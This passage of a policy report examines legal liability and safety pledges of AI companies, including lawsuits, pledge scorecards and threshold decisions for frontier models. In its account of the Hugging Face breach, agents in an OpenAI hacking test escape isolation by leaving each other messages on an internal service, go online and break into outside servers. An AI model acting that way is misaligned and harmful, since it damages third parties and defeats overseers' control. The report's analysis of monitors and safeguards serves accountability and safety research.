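Negligence law lets victims make the company pay for more of the harm. A victim usually has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused her loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care similar to the inequality above. Under his test, a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In the example, the delay costs 100 and the expected harm to everyone is 500, so a company that carried on would be negligent. If every victim could sue and win, h would rise from 1,000 to 50,000 and the company would act on the warning without any other pressure.

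Courts seldom have such exact numbers, so they often look at what other companies do. Voluntary pledges can therefore acquire legal force without a new statute. If most developers test before release whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test will struggle to convince a jury that it took reasonable care. A plaintiff can also use the company's own framework to show that the company knew about a danger and had a practical way to reduce it.

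Following common practice is evidence that a company took reasonable care, but a court can still find it negligent. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and most tug owners did not supply one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tug owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

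Responding to California's lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson said the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That could help OpenAI if it shows that no known precaution would have worked, but not if precautions existed and the companies had all neglected them.

Negligence law works badly when the victim has little reason to sue. Hugging Face reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed only five customer datasets, and indicated that it would not take legal action. Nvidia then agreed to buy Hugging Face. Even a victim who wants to sue may struggle, because many American courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The harm may also be more than the company can pay. If the company in the example were worth only 5,000, even the certainty of losing everything in court would raise p·h to only 50, half the cost of the delay.

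### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that does not claim to have been hacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). This appears to be the first lawsuit over the breach. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's computers without permission. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that once Hugging Face had declined to act, it was important that "somebody do it". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

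LASST faces two obvious difficulties. California's anti-hacking law prohibits intentional access, and OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company intended its agents to break in. LASST also relies on the state's unfair competition law, which since 2004 has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property.

The state doesn't need to show such a loss. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the same unfair competition law, and also called its testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people. He argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A court would make a similar calculation under Hand's test, but the state can ask a judge to act before the worst has happened. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,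 alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta also calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability would also matter in a negligence case, because a company only has to guard against dangers it could reasonably have expected.

The fines California is seeking could be very small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed, the total would be $88 million. The greater threat is that California also wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK described the case on 17 November.

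According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is seeking a stricter measure, a court order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If he won, OpenAI would need an outsider's approval before continuing, much as it would under a safety case with an independent reviewer.

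In November 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over what she described as an apparent intrusion into banks by uncontrolled agents. The investigation may not lead to charges.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A safety promise is usually not a contract with the public, so an ordinary citizen cannot sue a company just for breaking it. But customers may have relied on what the company said. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions, but not that the company meant to mislead them.

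California makes a claim of this kind under its own law. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If the state can prove all this, the assurance looks much more like a false statement of fact than the White House Accord's wording about what each company "should" do. Eight other states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer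 Laws*). Those cases concern a consumer product rather than laboratory tests, but they also depend on what the company told its customers.

The FTC is also investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts, an official confirmed on 30 September, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as the agency confirmed to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also asked for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, presumably to compare the companies' advertising with their conduct. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. When Infobae reported on 4 November, the FTC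 had taken no enforcement action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has rejected a defence companies might use, that their AI systems acted on their own. He told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions. If that is true of the incidents under investigation, the companies will find that defence harder to make.

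Even a successful FTC case may take years to hurt a company. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, and it can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A penalty seven years away makes S in the inequality smaller for any executive who expects to have left by then.

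Deception law can also lead companies to write worse promises. A vague promise is harder to prove false than an exact one, so a careful lawyer will prefer it unless a statute requires the company to publish a specific framework and follow it.

### What investors could claim

Anthropic's stock-market flotation added another group of people who can sue it. Anthropic (2026) announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission had declared the company's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, and its shares began trading the next day. People who bought the shares can sue if a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits something investors needed to know, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

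The sums could be far larger than California's fines. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If such a falsehood caused the price to fall 10% below that, the loss on those shares would be about $8.1 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, so they would have to fall by about a third to reach that price. Investors can also sue over misleading statements that a company makes later, but they generally have to prove that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it.

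Anthropic has protected itself by warning investors about many risks in its IPO filing, which will make it hard for those who buy to complain that they weren't told. It devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, including lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. It warned that models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

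A warning to investors does not protect a company if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had done this with a software flaw that had exposed users' data. Suppose an AI company tells investors that it might lack time to test a model properly, when its staff have already skipped tests to meet a launch date. The investors could argue that the warning was misleading. This gives executives a reason to find out what their safety teams are doing before signing the next filing.

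Vague optimism carries much less legal risk for a company than specific claims do. Anthropic wrote that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Investors could hardly sue over the first statement, since it is only a belief about the future.

Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. Anthropic would suffer from a rival's incident however careful it had been, so that part of the risk gives it a financial reason to want rivals to act on their warnings but no extra reason to act on its own.

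## Whether companies keep their pledges: the scored comparisons

A company has little to lose by breaking a promise if nobody checks. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have checked by turning companies' promises into lists of questions and scoring the answers. The best company scored 83% on one list and 34% on another, mainly because the lists measure different things. Some researchers ask whether a company has published evidence that it kept its promises. Others ask how much it promised, or how responsible its conduct looks to outside experts.

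### The White House promises as 30 questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments themselves. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough to show that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 if it had not, which made 480 judgements in all. They counted only what the companies had deliberately released by 31 December 2024, so leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

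Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score for each. They call the initial agreement substantial, but two people who chose yes or no by coin flip would agree on about 240 pairs. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. One commitment simply includes "protecting children", for example, so the scorers had to decide what would count.

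For example, to earn the point for red-teaming coverage, a company had to show that its red-teaming covered all the risks named in the White House text, including tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. Amazon had described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use, so it scored 0.

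Anthropic scored 1, and OpenAI was the only other company to earn the point. The recorded reason for Anthropic's point covers national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication. Another entry credits Anthropic with evaluating autonomous replication, so it may well have deserved the point, but the scorers seem to have held Amazon to a stricter standard of proof.

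Meta scored 0. A year after the first companies signed, its spokesperson told Transformer, for the article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that Meta did not test specifically for self-replication. It did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. Testing for hacking may be a sensible way to look for the danger, but the commitments list self-replication separately, so the zero seems fair.

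### What the sixteen companies could show

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic had 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. The average was 53.3%, although different versions of the abstract give 52%, 53% and 54%. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%. It had signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off, whereas every other company had signed at least fifteen months before the cut-off.

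The average hides large differences between promises, as these examples from the results show.

| Promise | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Red-team with outside experts | 8 |
| Red-team inside the company | 7 |
| Report the results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cover all the listed risks when red-teaming | 2 |
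| Share information about risks with government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All sixteen companies publicly described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluation results. Companies averaged 35% on the three red-teaming indicators, which come closest to the search for danger, the first part of Donelan's smoke alarm. The scores don't cover thresholds because the White House commitments had none.

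Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, averaging 92.2%, but many got full credit because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Anthropic made none and received four points as a result. Without the questions on marking, its overall score would have been 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their abstract, with eleven companies at zero, but 22.9% in their detailed results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which they list among the eleven in the text but give full marks in the tables. The commitment has the lowest average either way. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about security, but at least one had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so the others could probably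 have disclosed more.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Since the September group had only two months less to act, the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this is a selection effect, in which a programme wrongly appears successful because the companies that joined it already differed from the rest.

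Inflection AI's score supports the researchers' suspicion. The company signed in July with the others but scored 36.7%, below the September average. The other six early signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, and they averaged 74.4%. So the higher scores seem to go with being a large developer rather than with signing early. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence on two of the information-sharing indicators, but that explains at most about 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and everyone else.

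### How much the safety frameworks promise

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's count of frameworks left out eight of the twenty signatories, although two of them, IBM and Samsung, had published something more limited. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts all eight as having broken the promise, while *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* names only the other six. So either 60% or 70% of the signatories had kept the promise, some of them late, depending on whether IBM and Samsung count.

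A company could keep this promise with a very weak document. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface complained that the first frameworks were full of phrases such as "we may decide" (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Sara Hooker of Cohere said her company had concentrated on privacy, security, data and the effects of its models across languages, while others wrote about "more sci fi, long-term risks". Two companies could therefore meet the same deadline with documents on largely different subjects.

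Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French risk management nonprofit, scored the content of the twelve frameworks. They based their 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% on one it covered moderately well, and 100% on one where nothing could be improved. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

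Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on describing how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model. The companies did much worse at saying who would challenge that decision. Eight had no executive in charge of risk, seven did not mention internal audits of their risk management, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and hardly any described a way to look for dangers they had not already thought of.

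These percentages rate what a company promised in its framework, whether or not the company follows it. A company that ignored an excellent framework would still score well. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of this problem. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, which is a short report on a model and its tests.

The low scores also reflect the choice of standard. The researchers call their criteria aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Cohere lost marks partly because it disagrees with the researchers about which risks deserve attention. It left out self-replication and nuclear weapons because it considered research on how AI might cause such harm still immature. A more practical comparison is the "peer ceiling": a company that copied the best existing answer on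 every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore promise far more without inventing anything.

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which used 65 criteria. Anthropic led those too, with 35%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, but this does not prove that they had become less careful, because SaferAI changed what it scored. In 2024 it gave credit for anything a company had published, including research and system cards. It then switched to scoring only the frameworks, which lowers the scores of companies whose research is stronger than their promises.

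### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators within each area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

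Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks, Anthropic led with a B-, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, although neither had published a framework. The institute says these two grades largely reflect the rules Chinese companies work under.

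The experts saw much more than the wording of promises, so the Index is a better guide to a company's general conduct than SaferAI's scores, but a worse one to whether the company kept its promises. The Seoul commitments are only one of its 37 indicators. Two others are whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company could keep all its promises and still lose marks on those two.

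The institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies, and it has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and choose their own safeguards. The objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

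The Index and SaferAI's ratings are also not fully independent. The institute graded frameworks using SaferAI's list of indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the scoring. When both find that thresholds are vague, their agreement rests partly on this shared material.

The results for Google and Meta depend heavily on the scoring method. The table includes an older comparison by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which scored the policies companies published for the Bletchley summit against the British government's recommendations.

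| Comparison | What it scored | Google or Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre | Policies, against British recommendations | 75% | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House promises | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content of the safety framework | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Safety practice as a whole | C | D+ |

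Google is clearly ahead on three of the four comparisons, but Meta leads by one point in the comparison of frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. A government would need different columns of figures to judge which company was safer and which had bound itself more tightly.

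Changes in the grades over time are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition of the Index to an F, and OpenAI from a C+ to a C. But between editions the institute had added indicators on major incidents and military work, and one new expert had joined the panel. xAI had also stopped answering the questionnaire, which may explain some of its fall. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the questionnaire was already affecting discussions inside companies, but nobody has tested whether the grades improve what companies do.

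### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Scores also tend to leave out timing, which was central to the best-known argument about a broken Seoul promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later, after it had already opened the model to free users of its chatbot. Critics complained that the card contained little about the safety tests.

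Google first said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

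Google defended its testing, but the letter was mainly about what the public could see and when. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency about how they carried out their commitments, but set no deadline for reporting on each model. Google therefore has a fair case that it complied with the wording, though its critics have the better case about the purpose. A report on a model's dangers is most useful before people start using the model, and calling a release experimental does not make the model less capable when someone misuses it.

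In July 2025 an MP asked what the British government was doing to make sure that signatories honoured their promises. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She did not name any company, mention a penalty, or say how the government would decide whether a company had broken its word.

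A yes-or-no score at the end of 2025 would have given Google the same credit for its Gemini 2.5 Pro report as if it had published the report on the day the model was released.

### What a score can show

Suppose a company keeps a share k of its promises. When it keeps one, it publishes convincing evidence with probability d. When it breaks one, it still earns the point with probability f, perhaps because the scorer accepts something weak. Its expected score is

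S = k·d + (1 − k)·f

Two companies can get the same score even if one kept more of its promises. Suppose one company made 100 promises and kept 70. It publishes evidence for 70% of those it kept, which earns 49 points, and gets credit for 10% of the 30 it broke, which adds 3. A second company kept only 50 of its 100 promises but publishes more, so it earns 45 points for those it kept and 7 for those it broke. Both companies score 52%, which is close to the real average for the White House commitments.

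Both kinds of error appear in the study by Wang and colleagues. Adobe said that it red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but did not make clear which risks it covered, so it scored 0 for internal red-teaming. Adobe may have done everything it promised. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to report to the public, and the researchers acknowledge that a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing anything. They argue that companies that made such public promises should be willing to show what they did. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but missing evidence does not prove that a company broke its promise.

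Weak compliance can earn full marks too. The researchers gave Google, Microsoft and Meta a point for paying outsiders who find faults in their AI systems. A few months before the cut-off, Transformer had reported that all three programmes excluded important problems, such as tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. The companies could say that they had kept the promise, because the White House had not specified which faults the rewards must cover. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, although Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in 2024, into a single week. A yes-or-no question about whether a company tested its models does not measure how long the testing lasted.

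Companies could make the scores more accurate by publishing more. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside what it has done to meet them, and suggest that every signatory report within about six months of making a promise. An auditor with access to internal records could also check promises whose details a company has good reason to keep secret, such as those about security.

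But even perfect compliance would not show that the pledge changed anything. If a company already tested its models for help with biological weapons and then promised to do so, it could score 100% without altering its plans. Wang and colleagues' method makes this hard to rule out. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but no company signed until that July, so a company could have earned a point for something it did before signing. The pledge might still matter by keeping the company from dropping the practice later, but a single score cannot show that either.

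### A study that could detect a change

Researchers would need to know what companies did before they signed, and what similar companies did without signing. Suppose future signatories already followed 40% of the practices they would later promise, while comparable companies that never signed followed 30%. Two years after the pledge, the figures are 70% and 50%.

A study that looked only at the later date would find that signatories kept 70% of their promises and were 20 points ahead of everyone else. But they were already 10 points ahead before they signed. They then improved by 30 points, while the other companies improved by 20 without promising anything. The best estimate of the pledge's effect is the difference between those improvements, or 10 points.

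This method, known as difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing the groups' scores from several earlier years. If the future signatories were already improving faster, the 10 points may only be a continuation of that trend.

The researchers should measure quantities wherever they can. For each major model, they could record how many days passed between its release and the first report on its safety tests, how long outside testers had access to it, and how many risks the company tested for out of those it had promised to cover. Gemini 2.5 Pro would count as about three weeks late, and a hurried week of tests would count for less than a thorough month. To limit bias, the scorers should work from passages with the company's name and the date removed. They would also need dated internal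 records, such as test plans and logs of who had access to the weights, because companies may simply have started to publish more after they signed.

Finding a fair comparison group would be the hardest part. Few leading developers stayed out of the Seoul commitments, and two that did, DeepSeek and Alibaba, work under Chinese rules that were changing at the same time. Companies that didn't sign may also copy those that did, which would make the pledge look less effective than it was. With only sixteen or twenty signatories, a study could probably detect a large effect but not a small one.

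One way around this is to compare a company's progress on what it promised with its progress on what it didn't. The White House pledge on marking AI-generated content covered sound and pictures but not text. If a company made equal progress on all three, the pledge was probably not the reason. The pledge is more likely to have mattered if the company improved only on sound and pictures, although text is also harder to mark. Apple signed a year after the first group, so researchers could also compare what it did during that year with what the companies that had already signed did.

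Nobody appears to have done such a study for the pledges of 2023 and 2024, and it becomes harder as staff leave and companies delete old pages. Researchers could still do one for the White House Accord of September 2026, because it is recent. Its signatories have agreed to hire auditors. If those auditors record which controls each company had before it signed, and publish at least a summary, outsiders could test the charge that the companies only promised to do what they were already doing.

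## What companies did when warnings came, 2025 to 2026

The warnings of 2025 and 2026 are evidence of how companies behave when a test result threatens a launch, which a scorecard cannot show. In four cases, a company added safeguards when it could not rule out that a new model had reached one of its thresholds. In other cases, AI agents broke into other people's computers before their developer understood what the agents were doing.

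### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Evaluators had found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to a TIME article that Obsolete described. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explained that Anthropic's framework required a stricter standard for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below one. Opus 4 was in the second group.

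Under the old standard, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. The new standard, ASL-3, required stronger barriers to misuse and enough security to resist sophisticated non-state attackers.

The new safeguards were ready on the day of release. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on them while its newest model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. Outsiders could read how the safeguards worked, but only Anthropic decided what its test results meant.

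### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that could research questions, use websites and run code for its users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would act as if the model could.

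Under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In June 2025, the company said its models were approaching that threshold for biology and described the safeguards it was strengthening. This gave it about a month to prepare before it published the "High" rating in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July.

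*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, points out that ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI rated "High", scored about the same on tests for dangerous capabilities as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released without that rating. The agent's extra tools may explain the difference. If they don't, OpenAI was either too strict with the agent or too lenient with o3, and readers of its framework could not have predicted which model would get the rating. The analysis also says the rating mattered because it changed OpenAI's safety argument. Until then OpenAI had argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but now it was arguing that one was safe because its safeguards worked.

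NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for letting many outsiders attack the safeguards before release. It said that whether the safeguards would prevent misuse depended on questions that were still open.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" for cybersecurity, again because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model it considered less capable of hacking. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI also kept the most advanced uses for trusted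 customers and offered $10 million in credits to people building defences.

The private tester Irregular found little reason for alarm. Its *Model Evaluation* reported that the model solved 86% of Irregular's short network-security tasks but failed to stay on track in attacks with several stages. Overall, Irregular judged the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2. A cautious company should expect some alarms of this kind. But if Irregular was right, a person whose suspicious request was sent to GPT-5.2 instead still had the help of a similarly capable model.

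Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by not following its own framework. The framework called for models with "High" cyber risk to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, according to a second Fortune article (2026). OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had written in the system card that a model needed the safeguards only if its cyber ability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, Fortune reported.

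OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it published this interpretation in the same document that announced the release. The rule therefore became clear to outsiders only after the company had applied it in its own favour. By Donelan's yardstick, OpenAI had made the trigger known but not how it would respond. The danger that the missing safeguards were meant to address was also real, as other OpenAI models showed in July.

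### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave its most serious rating to GPT-6 Astra. After a few days of tests and some expert assessments, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, and it said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

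Because a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August it said a significant number of the paused projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It was the first model to receive the rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and warned ordinary customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. AFP reported that the rollout to selected organisations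 began on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

OpenAI had two main reasons for thinking the release safe enough. In a test that used tricks to get past the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of attempts and Astra never did. Both results are improvements, but OpenAI designed and graded both tests. Astra also still answered about one in twelve forbidden requests in the first test, which left filters and monitors to catch the rest.

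Of the four ratings, Astra's is the best evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI announced the warning within a day, stopped some of its own work and limited what it released. But less than three weeks earlier, it had discovered that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. Politicians and journalists were watching closely, and nobody can say whether the company would have been as open under less scrutiny.

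### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, two models taking a hacking test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had run them without the safeguards that its customers' models have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service, got online through it, and used login details that other people had carelessly published. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

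The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test |
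| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a breach |
| 19 July | A second security alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and shuts down the test |
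| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI's staff noticed part of the problem about six weeks before the breach, and an automatic alarm sounded two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised both warnings. The people who led the response in July either had not been told what the team saw in May or did not grasp its importance, so they repaired the damaged service and let the tests restart. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

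OpenAI learned of its own role partly by accident. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with its own attacker. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted this moment in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the test the same day and told the public the next day.

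OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the alarm of 27 June had already given staff two weeks' warning, and they left the test running. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alarms is more useful. It expects staff to pause the work if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. This makes pausing the default, which it was not in June.

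### Whether the framework had required a pause

In the week after OpenAI's announcement, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might already have crossed a threshold at which the company's policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI has never accepted this. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" and describes Astra as the first model it has designated "Critical".

The experts have a good argument, because the incident was close to meeting the second criterion for "Critical", a new kind of attack on a hardened target, carried out from a general goal. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", that no human had directed them, and that several of the flaws they exploited were previously unknown.

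OpenAI could argue that its thresholds apply to a model, while hundreds of agents carried out the breach, pooling their discoveries and in some cases using far more computing power than any customer gets. One agent alone might have failed. But models are easy to copy, so a framework that leaves out what many copies can do together will underestimate the model. OpenAI could also argue that one company's servers are not "many" critical systems. That objection applies only to the first route to "Critical", because the number of targets does not matter for the second.

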